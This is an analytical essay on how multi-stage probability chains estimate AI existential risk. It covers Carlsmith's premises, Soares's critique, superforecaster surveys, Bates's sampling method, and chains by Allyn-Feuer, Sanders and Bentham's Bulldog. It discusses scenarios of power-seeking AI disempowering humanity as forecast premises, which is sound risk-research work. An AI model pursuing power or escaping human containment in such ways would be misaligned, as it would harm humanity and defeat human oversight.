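In both versions of the calculation, the variances of the six premises make up about 41% of the total variance, and the covariance between them makes up the other 59%. Reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others, so their totals differed much more than their answers to any single question would suggest.

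### Soares's objection

Soares thought the 5% was far too low, and he blamed both the individual numbers and the method. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) starts from a three-premise version of the argument in the report's appendix, where Carlsmith gives 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being hard and 20% to the resulting systems causing a catastrophe, for a product of about 5%. Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%.

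Part of this gap comes from a disagreement about what AI failures would look like. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he expects few warnings on that scale. If one came, he expects civilisation to waste it, as he thinks it wasted the coronavirus as a warning about engineered pandemics. Carlsmith found the coronavirus example fairly compelling, but replied that an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people would probably provoke research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building such systems. Soares agreed that this particular disaster might change minds but thought such a specific outcome unlikely. Carlsmith also conceded that worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may overlap more with worlds of total disempowerment than he had allowed, and he had been considering changing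 his disempowerment figure for that reason.

Soares criticizes the method as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who want to look uncertain give each premise a probability near 50%, which pulls the product towards 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. He notes that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, and suspects that the format produced it.

The coincidence is weak evidence. Carlsmith's own figures run from 40% to 95%, so he does not seem to have simply put each premise near 50%. His three-premise version also comes to about 5%, whereas the drift Soares describes should have raised it. This test is also weak, because Carlsmith tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions and admits he had grown used to thinking in six premises.

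Soares's stronger point, which Yudkowsky also made about Trump, is that people raise the later probabilities too little after supposing that the earlier stages passed. He attributes the link between the premises to some common cause. His own six quick figures multiply to 69%, less than the 77% from three premises, and he concluded that he too had failed to make his later probabilities extreme enough.

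Carlsmith agreed with the general principle and asked what the common cause might be. He suggested a very fast takeoff, a generally incompetent civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He could not see why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well institutions respond. If there is a common cause, he would rather make it a separate premise and estimate its probability openly. For Trump's nomination, that would mean estimating the probability that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

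### Which outcome needs many things to go right

The report's appendix restates the argument in terms of survival, keeping the same structure, and arrives at a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This did not persuade Soares, because in that version humanity survives if any one of the premises is false. A forecaster who gives each premise a middling probability will therefore overestimate survival.

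Soares gave an example in which survival has three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent to handle it. Someone trying to be modest might assign these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and would conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Soares did not endorse these figures. He meant to show that the same modest way of assigning probabilities can lead to a 5% or a 77.5% chance of doom, depending on whether doom or survival is the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

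Carlsmith replied that the example works only if all three conditions are necessary, and he thought they clearly were not. Humanity might survive a shorter wait, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. An illustrative calculation supports him. If people are certain to survive when all three conditions hold and have a 30% chance when any of them fails, the probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%, about twice the figure in the example.

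Carlsmith's general answer was that some claims do require many things to happen and should be broken into parts, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. The skill is in identifying how many separate conditions a claim has and listing that many. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least two conditions, that AI arrives and that it kills or disempowers everyone, and he considered three close to the minimum. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he had made the related point that a forecaster who refuses to break a claim down may overlook how many things it requires.

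He also denied that his premises miss most of the risk. Almost any AI takeover would involve a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control. A takeover could still happen without meeting all his premises if incentives were weak, or if alignment were easy and people blundered anyway, but he did not think these cases held more than half the probability. Including them would therefore at most double the estimate, from 5% to 10%, so nearly all of the gap to 77% has to come from the credences themselves.

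### What correlation between reviewers can show

A later analysis on the forum LessWrong used the reviewers' answers to look for dependence between the premises. Its author converted each credence to log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and calculated the correlation across reviewers for each pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

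The coin-toss model wrongly assumes that the 15 correlations are independent. All of them come from the same few reviewers, and each premise appears in five. If timelines correlates with disempowerment, and disempowerment with alignment difficulty, then timelines will tend to correlate with alignment difficulty. Positive results therefore come in clusters, and a count as high as 13 arises by chance more often than the coin-toss figure implies. The author acknowledged this problem in a footnote and advised readers to put almost no trust in the test. A better test would randomly shuffle the answers to each premise among the reviewers thousands of times and count how often 13 or more correlations come out positive.

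Recalculating the correlations from the published figures again gives 13 positive ones, but one of them is only 0.006. The result also depends on Soares's estimates. He gave one combined figure of 95% for the second and third premises and another for the last three, so the author split each into equal parts, which made all five parts very high. That split itself produces some of the measured correlation. Without Soares, only 10 of the 15 correlations are positive, and 15 coin tosses would give at least 10 heads about 15% of the time.

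Even a real correlation between reviewers' answers would not show that any reviewer had set the later probabilities too low. If half of a panel were sure that every premise had a 90% chance and the other half were sure that it had a 30% chance, their answers to any two premises would correlate perfectly. Yet each member would have multiplied correctly to get 53% or 0.07%. Soares's complaint is about dependence within one person's uncertainty, whereas correlation between people measures how much they differ from one another.

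The correlation matters to a reader who is unsure whom to believe. Someone who gives the two imaginary camps equal weight should average their overall probabilities, which gives 27%. Averaging the camps' probabilities for each premise gives 60% every time, and multiplying those averages gives less than 5%. The methods also give different results for the ten real reviewers who gave probabilities for all six premises. Averaging their overall probabilities gives 17%, while multiplying their average for each premise gives 7.6%.

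The difference arises because the early premises are evidence about which reviewers to trust. A reader who started out trusting all ten equally, and then saw the first four premises come true, should now mainly trust the reviewers who expected that. Reweighting the reviewers this way raises the average for disempowerment from 57% to 81%. The LessWrong analysis makes this argument in words, and it is a better argument than the count of correlations. It applies to anyone who thinks the pessimists might be right, including Carlsmith, though it depends on how much trust the pessimists deserved at the start.

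One way to check a person's probabilities is to compare the product of their premise probabilities with their direct estimate. A few reviewers supplied both in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Ben Garfinkel was surprised that his credences multiplied to 0.4%, and would have predicted something closer to "a couple percent". He thought the number of premises might have biased him downwards, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to the idea. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he reported 65%, citing the multiple-stage fallacy as one reason. Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and Soares all had products lower than their considered views, which is what the fallacy would produce. However, all three volunteered the comparison, and a direct estimate may also include routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

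### The superforecasters' answers

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records on earlier questions. They answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). For each premise, the last column below shows his original total with only that premise changed to the superforecasters' median.

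| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total with their figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher joint probability than Carlsmith did, 42% against his 21%. They gave the last three, which concern what happens after deployment, a much lower one, 0.5% against his 25%. The disempowerment premise accounts for more of that difference than the other two. The superforecasters apparently expected people to build dangerous systems and then contain them.

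The forecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, but their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. This does not necessarily mean that any forecaster was inconsistent, because the median of the products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters assign two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The gap between 1% and 0.2% therefore does not settle the multiple-stage charge. The survey also asked each forecaster whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly, and those answers bear on the charge.

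The superforecasters' answers also varied with the wording of the question. They gave an 80% chance to APS systems by 2070, but only a 40% chance to artificial general intelligence by the same date when asked about it separately. Using 40% instead of 80% would halve the product of their premise probabilities. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds are defined differently, so both answers can be right, but he wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap. If general AI does arrive by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that AI out of human control causes an existential catastrophe by 2200.

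Carlsmith moved only a little toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how well their records carry over to questions that take decades to resolve. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. He was least willing to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he considers largely an ethical question about whether a future that AI systems control against humanity's will could still be a good one. Without that premise, the gap narrows from a factor of 25 to about ten, as the other five premises multiply to 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

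## Replacing single probabilities with distributions, 2022 and 2023

Carlsmith, his reviewers and the superforecasters each gave a single number for every premise. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist writing as Froolow, replaced the single numbers with ranges of answers. Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and concluded that this risk is more likely than not below 3%.

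The essay was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at 15% and offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind. The fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans drastically. Open Philanthropy awarded the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own 2023 contest, but noted that its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

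### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Bates could not directly reuse the reviewers' answers, because Carlsmith's premises have a deadline of 2070 and do not separate AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately misuse. So Bates surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that AGI would be invented and added a stage to exclude misuse.

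| Stage, given the ones above | All 42 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until AGI disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
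| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages for the stages are geometric means of odds. Bates turned each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied the *n* respondents' odds together, took the *n*th root and converted the result back into a probability. This average gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. For answers of 50% and 99%, it gives 91%, while the ordinary mean is 74.5%. The calculation doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so Bates changed them to 1% and 99%.

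Bates thought disempowerment explained almost all of the gap between the experts and the full group. Putting the experts' 75.9% for disempowerment into the full group's chain raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, closing a little over half of the gap.

To get a distribution, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens when plausible estimates imply many civilisations. A program picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six stages, then multiplies the answers. A single draw might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment. After 5,000 draws, the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

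Low answers have so much influence because high ones cannot make up for them. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product is only 1.3% even if another is raised to 100%.

The comparison between 18.7% and 1.6% overstates the effect of the sampling. Most answers about single stages were above one half, where the geometric mean of odds tends to exceed the ordinary mean. The products were mostly small, so their geometric mean of odds falls below their ordinary mean. With ordinary means throughout, the six stage averages multiply to 9.74%, and the mean of the 5,000 products is 9.65%. One commenter on the forum pointed out that this number could be found without a simulation.

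Bates's own sensitivity checks also weakened the claim that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world. One check used only the experts' answers. The other used the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, with the probability for timelines set to 100% and the remaining odds multiplied by 1.5 to match the Future Fund's estimate. In both, only 35% to 40% of the draws gave a risk below 3%, so a risk above 3% was more likely. Bates still took the checks as support because the distributions all leaned towards low risk.

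A commenter suggested another check, on the effect of extreme answers. Someone who gives extreme answers to three questions can distort about 7% of the random draws, which mix answers from different respondents, compared with 2.4% if each respondent's answers stay together. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a few very low answers, and Bates says some of the survey questions were ambiguous.

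### What uncertainty does to a product

For any two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*,

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + Cov(*x*, *y*)

If two factors are independent, their covariance is zero and the mean of their product is the product of their means. The same holds for any number of independent factors. A modeller can therefore spread out every input as widely as the limits of 0 and 1 allow without changing the mean of the product, as long as the mean of each input stays the same.

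Suppose a catastrophe has three stages, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.5 or 0.01. The mean for each stage is 0.255. If the stages are independent, the product has four possible values:

| Stages at 0.5 | Product | Chance of this case |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12.5% | 1/8 |
| Two | 0.25% | 3/8 |
| One | 0.005% | 3/8 |
| None | 0.0001% | 1/8 |

The mean is 0.255³, or about 1.7%, the same as if every stage had been fixed at 0.255. Nearly all of it comes from the one case in eight where every stage is at 0.5. But half the cases are at 0.005% or below, and the geometric mean is about 0.04%.

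Now suppose that the stages move together, so that all three are at 0.5 or all three are at 0.01. The product is then equally likely to be 12.5% or 0.0001%, and its mean nearly quadruples to 6.25%. Positive correlation raises the mean because the high values coincide more often. The geometric mean is still about 0.04%, because it depends only on the average log of each stage, which correlation doesn't change. An analyst who reports only the geometric mean would therefore miss this increase.

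Bates's method removes any correlation between answers in the survey because it mixes answers from different people. A commenter proposed measuring the effect by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the random draws. Bates did this and got a mean of 17.3% instead of about 9.6%, and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3% instead of 1.6%. The two sets do not match exactly because some answers are missing, but positive correlation would produce differences in this direction.

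Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs, but judged that an error of this size hardly matters when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. Bates had also calculated the correlations between answers and found more than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment stage. But the correction is decisive for a funder who uses the mean, because 9.6% would be well below the Future Fund's 15%, while 17.3% is slightly above it.

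### Which average should guide a decision

Forum commenters mainly debated whether 1.6% can be anyone's probability of catastrophe. In Bates's results, 7.6% of the draws gave a risk above 35%. If the share of draws at each risk level is the chance of living in a world with that risk, the worlds above 35% alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total probability, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

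One commenter made the same point with a bet. A player wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or 98% of the time. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the player does not know which. Winning pays $80 and losing costs $20. Using the ordinary mean of the two chances, 25%, the bet gains $5 on average. Using the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 9%, it appears to lose $11. Over many bets, with the coins chosen afresh each time, the player will win a quarter of the time, so refusing would be a mistake.

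Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for pooling forecasts. Another commenter cited two large evaluations in which it had beaten both the ordinary mean and the median, but said the ordinary mean should be used when the opinions come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. If forecasters are reading the same evidence with some noise, a confident forecast may carry extra information. But if one forecaster thinks AI will be easy to contain and another thinks containing it will be impossible, at most one of them is right, and the situation is closer to that of the two coins.

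Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and said the distribution was the point of the essay. In the comments, Bates compared AI risk to a house with a 10% yearly chance of fire. The owner then learns that one bad electrician worked in the neighbourhood. If he wired the house, the chance is 50%, and if not, it is 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the right response is to rewire or sell if it was the bad electrician and to do very little if it wasn't.

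The example shows why a distribution can be useful, but it does not support the 1.6%. Until the owner finds out, the fair price of fire insurance still depends on the 10%. The example also relies on a fact that the owner can look up. A 10% risk can be divided into equal chances of a 1% risk and a 19% risk, or into a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. Both average to 10%, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. Dividing the risk helps only if the division reflects something people could learn or change.

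The distribution built from Bates's survey may not show how likely we are to live in a safe world. The survey asked for single probabilities, so it recorded how much respondents disagreed but not how uncertain each of them was. Suppose one respondent thinks survival depends on a fair coin toss in 2040, while another thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. Both would answer 50%, as a commenter noted, although only the second believes that research could reveal which world this is. Half of the draws fell below 3%, but that figure describes the respondents' combined opinions. Reading it as a chance of living in a safe world requires assuming that the truth is distributed as the opinions are.

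Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, explain why the method works for the Fermi paradox but misleads for AI risk. The Fermi paradox concerns the probability that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy. If a coin toss decides between ten billion civilisations and none, the mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. Uncertainty about the factors does raise that probability. The question about AI is how likely a catastrophe is, which is the mean of the uncertain probabilities. If a coin toss decides between a 3% and a 33% risk, the risk is 18%.

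Bates's draws are more useful for finding which stages matter. Bates compared draws with a total risk below 3% to draws with a total risk above 35%. Answers on the incentives stage were similar in both groups, since nearly everyone had put it close to 1. Answers on disempowerment differed sharply, and one below about 50% indicated a low-risk draw. Bates concluded that research on whether people could contain a hostile AI would be especially valuable. The superforecasters also disagreed most with Carlsmith on the disempowerment stage.

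### A race between catastrophe and alignment

All of these calculations keep Carlsmith's structure, in which an AI catastrophe happens if every stage goes wrong, regardless of the order of other events. In a second essay, written for Open Philanthropy's contest, Bates made the order matter. In this version, solving alignment prevents an AI catastrophe only if it happens first, and an earlier catastrophe from another source also prevents one.

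The new model simulates which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a permanent world dictatorship. AI always arrives before 2070. The probabilities of the stages stay fixed at the survey averages, but the program draws the timelines at random from the respondents' answers. It runs the simulation thousands of times and counts how often each outcome comes first. Allowing for time reduced the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

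The respondents' median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, while their median for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always put alignment after catastrophe. But the ranges overlap, and about 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe. As an illustration, suppose the dates for catastrophe and alignment are normally distributed around 2055 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the dates are independent, alignment comes first 41% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because rapid AI progress would bring both forward, this falls to 23%. Drawing the dates independently therefore overstates the chance that alignment comes first if the two are positively correlated.

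Bates also varied AI's arrival date. Moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because alignment research had more time to succeed. On average, each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about a tenth of a percentage point, though Bates doubted that the model was good enough for such a precise conclusion.

Only part of the drop to 6.7% reflects better outcomes, because much of the missing probability went to pandemics, dictatorship and other disasters that occurred first. The model also treats alignment as a single event that ends the danger completely, and Bates wrote that a process with several steps might be more realistic. Finally, the model may count the chance of solving alignment twice, since respondents who thought researchers might solve it in time may already have lowered their probabilities for the later stages.

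Bates argued that analysts had spent years refining probabilities while almost nobody questioned the structure, and that an outsider had changed the answer by a third by altering one structural assumption. Bates did not claim to have a better model than Carlsmith's.

### The Analytica model

Martin and colleagues rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for drawing models as diagrams of linked variables, and put it online. Visitors can enter their own six probabilities, choose which of Carlsmith's reviewers to include, and give some more weight than others. The model can also treat the probabilities as uncertain. For each premise, it fits a bell curve to the log odds of the reviewers' answers, and it samples from the six curves independently.

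Because of that independence, the simulation rarely produces someone who is pessimistic about every premise, though such people are common in the data, and so it gives fewer high estimates of risk. With all the reviewers included, the fitted distribution implies that only about 5% of experts would put the risk above 27%. Yet of the ten reviewers who gave all six figures, three had products of 30% or more.

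The model's main sensitivity test starts from Carlsmith's own six credences and gradually widens the uncertainty around each. The median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75% at the widest setting shown, while the mean hardly changes. The mean's small decline is a side effect of keeping each premise's median fixed while its distribution widens.

Martin and colleagues call the fall in the median an illusion created by the framing. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so extra uncertainty lowers the median risk. In a model where survival requires many things to go right, which is how Soares sees the problem, the same extra uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the median risk. They wanted to compare both kinds of model in detail, since the right framing depends on how AI might cause a catastrophe, but they had built only Carlsmith's.

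They did add a rough allowance for the possibility that the whole argument is unreliable. The user considers several broad comparisons and judges how much risk they imply on their own. Some suggest more risk, such as the argument that AI, as a second intelligent species, might displace humans as humans displaced other animals. Others suggest less, such as the poor record of past predictions of human extinction, or the habit of forecasting disasters as if nobody would act to prevent them. The user then decides how much weight to give the six-premise model relative to these outside views.

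Suppose the combined risk is a simple weighted average, and the premises give 5% and count three times as much as the outside view. An outside estimate of 0.1% makes the combined risk 3.8%, and one of 30% makes it 11.3%. With equal weights, the same two estimates give 2.6% and 17.5%. The choice of comparison can matter more than any single premise, and there is less evidence to guide it. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside view more influence than the default setting.

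Workshop participants also questioned the stages themselves. They thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural step towards some takeovers, such as a quiet one in which AI systems gain power through manipulation and economic pressure. They noted that even if alignment is hard, careful developers may have aligned systems that help defend against the dangerous ones. Anyone estimating the later stages must then average over worlds with and without such defenders. Several participants wanted to split the alignment premise into the probability that somebody builds a misaligned system and the probability that aligned systems are hard to build. Widening the distribution around Carlsmith's single figure for that premise would not separate the two.

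## Longer chains of stages and what moves forecasters, 2023 to 2026

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered the paper in the same Open Philanthropy contest as Bates. The contest's judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

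They set a high bar, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at or below the cost of human labor, which they put at $25 an hour. The AI's cost includes robot bodies and a share of the training bill. An AI as clever as any human but too expensive to replace most workers would not count. The third column of the table shows the total if one stage became certain, and the last column gives their probabilities for 2100.

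| Stage, given the ones above | By 2043 | Total if certain | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AI | 60% | 0.7% | 85% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 0.7% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 0.9% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.6% | 90% |
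| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.6% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | | 41% |

Most of these numbers are judgements, but two come from small calculations. For running costs, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an AI needing as much computation as a human brain would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour on 2023 chips. They spread their uncertainty about how much computation AI will need evenly over ten orders of magnitude, and gave hardware a 50% chance of becoming about ten times cheaper and a 40% chance of about 100 times cheaper. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour add up to a 16% probability.

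That figure is sensitive to the cutoff. Another 10% of the probability falls on combinations that cost exactly $25 an hour on their grid, and counting those as cheap enough would raise the stage's probability to about 25% and the total to 0.6%. Leaving them out is defensible, since the $25 also has to cover robots and training.

The estimate for chips and electricity is supposed to assume that AI labour already costs less than $25 an hour, but it includes cases where the labour would cost far more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven possible requirements, from under 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to over a billion. They estimated the chance of meeting each and averaged the results with equal weight. At their figures of 50 chips per wafer and $2.50 an hour per chip, a billion wafers would cost about $1,100 for each of the trillion hours of labour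 they have in mind, and 100 million wafers would cost $110. Dropping the three largest requirements raises the stage's probability from 46% to 79%, and the overall probability to 0.7%.

### Their defence against the multiple-stage charge

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this objection themselves, under the heading "Is our framework a trick?", and conceded that a product of ten probabilities is almost certain to be low. They then argued that they had avoided two of the errors Yudkowsky had described. They said that their stages are too general for an alternative route to bypass, and that their one firm assumption is that the AI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips. As evidence that they had conditioned on earlier stages, they pointed out that several of their probabilities differ from the ones they would give without those stages. For example, they expect a world close to transformative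 AI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, but also to face a higher risk of war and regulation.

They did not answer Yudkowsky's remaining point, that people avoid numbers near 1. One of their forecasting principles is to avoid extreme confidence, and they applied it to each stage. They found it hard to put the chance of avoiding derailment by war above 80%, or by pandemics above 90%. The geometric mean of their ten stage probabilities is 58%, and a mean of 79% would raise the overall probability to 10%, the judges' lowest figure.

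The 2100 column is a partial answer. It shows that they give high probabilities to stages they think are easy and that their framework can produce 41%, but it doesn't show whether they were too cautious about 2043.

They also invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would reach 10%. They suggested that anyone who thinks robots are unnecessary should enter 100% for that stage. It is the easiest stage to dispute, because much valuable work happens on a computer, but the change raises the total only to 0.7%. Setting the software and political stages to 100% also leaves the total below 10%. Doubling every software and hardware probability, up to a limit of 100%, and removing the two stages about deliberate delay raises it to 14%.

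The derailment stages depend on when the technology would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that success by 2043 would probably come in the last five years before that deadline, so a delay of a few years would be enough to miss it. They say that anyone who expects the technology within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimate of the chance of derailment. A reader who is more optimistic about the technical stages should therefore also raise the probabilities of avoiding derailment, because changing only the technical ones makes the overall probability too low.

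### Which stages can be checked before 2043

The hardware stages are the easiest to compare with events because they rest on measurable rates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that computing power per dollar was improving by about 27% a year, which would make computing 38 times cheaper after 15 years. They put Nvidia's output of its main AI chips at very roughly 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023. Production would have to grow by 17% a year for 15 years to meet a requirement of a million wafers, by 36% for ten million, and by 58% for 100 million. A few years of faster growth would make the larger requirements look more attainable, but would not show how many wafers AI will need.

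No such series exists for the algorithm and learning stages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their argument on slow progress in self-driving cars, radiology, walking robots and simulating a worm's nervous system. Success in any of these would weaken their argument, but it would not show that the algorithms for nearly all human work exist.

A few uneventful years are weak evidence about the derailment stages. In May 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2025. No invasion came, but forecasts of 1% or 10% would have scored almost as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past the deadline. If the risk is constant and the years to late 2026 count as free of severe war, the remaining chance of one is about 35%. The chance that war does not cause such a delay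 then rises from 70% to 74%, and the total barely changes.

### Five stages to an AI catastrophe

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, used a shorter chain in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He listed five ways humanity could escape, each conditional on the earlier ones failing, and arrived at a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI.

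| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Total if it could not work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 8.6% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 8.6% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 6.5% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 3.2% |

Lowering every chance of escape by ten percentage points brings the total to 7.2%, and raising every one by ten points brings it to 0.7%.

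Bentham's Bulldog used round numbers to explain why a chain of stages should make people sceptical. If each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all do is 59%, and at 80% each it is about one in three. He accepted that people commit the multiple-stage fallacy, but said they also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply. He explicitly conditioned on the failure of the earlier escapes. He also thought the comparison with Silver's forecast failed, because if Trump survived three stages he would probably survive the rest, whereas misalignment after ordinary training still leaves a reasonable chance that other methods will work.

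Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that claiming to have conditioned on the earlier stages is not enough. He objected most to a passage in which Bentham's Bulldog recommended taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging a step by general experience instead of its particular circumstances. A conditional probability here applies to a specific world in which several safeguards have already failed, and Harms thinks general experience is a poor guide to such a world.

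The two alignment stages show how much this can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that each approach has a 95% chance of working, or hard, so that each has a 45% chance. Each approach on its own then works 70% of the time. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that the other methods work falls to 49%. The total rises from 2.6% to 4.4%. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that his second 70% already assumes ordinary training has failed, but then he must have given the other methods more than a 70% chance before taking that failure into account.

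Harms also listed routes that the chain leaves out. One power-seeking system might do the damage even if most were aligned, people might gradually lose control without any attack, or they might misuse an AI that obeys them. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated misuse separately at 8%, so his 2.6% for misalignment is only part of his estimate of the danger from AI.

### Putting a chain through tests

A forecaster can test a chain for consistency by splitting a stage. Bentham's Bulldog's shutdown stage requires a near miss and then a decision to shut the systems down in response. Probabilities of 80% and 75% for these two parts reproduce his 60% for the stage. A forecaster who cautiously gives each part 60% gets a 36% chance of shutdown, which raises the risk of catastrophe to 4.1%. Splitting a stage usually lowers a chain's total, but here it raises the total because both parts must happen for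 shutdown to prevent catastrophe.

Conversely, merging neighbouring stages lets a reader check whether their combined probability is plausible. The probabilities for the five derailment stages in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain multiply to 38%, which implies a 62% chance that regulation, caution by AI systems, war, disease or a slump would stop an otherwise successful project from meeting the deadline. A reader who accepted all five numbers might still find 62% too high. Bentham's Bulldog's two alignment stages combine to give a 91% chance that alignment gets solved one way or another, and he could ask whether he would have given that figure if asked for the combined probability first.

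The most drastic way to merge stages is to estimate the whole outcome directly, preferably before multiplying any probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders initially suspected that their answer would be below 10%, and were surprised when the product was a small fraction of a percent. They trusted the product more than their initial guess. A forecaster could equally respond to such a surprise by rechecking the stages, and the direct estimate is most useful for deciding whether to do that.

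A forecaster can also test an estimate by breaking the opposite outcome into new stages and estimating those independently. The probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 1, but simply subtracting the first answer from 1 tests nothing. Harms gave a parody of such a chain, in which humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Even a 99% chance of survival each year gives only a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance of doom. Anyone who accepted both this chain and the 2.6% estimate of doom would have probabilities of survival and doom that add up to about 40% instead of 100%.

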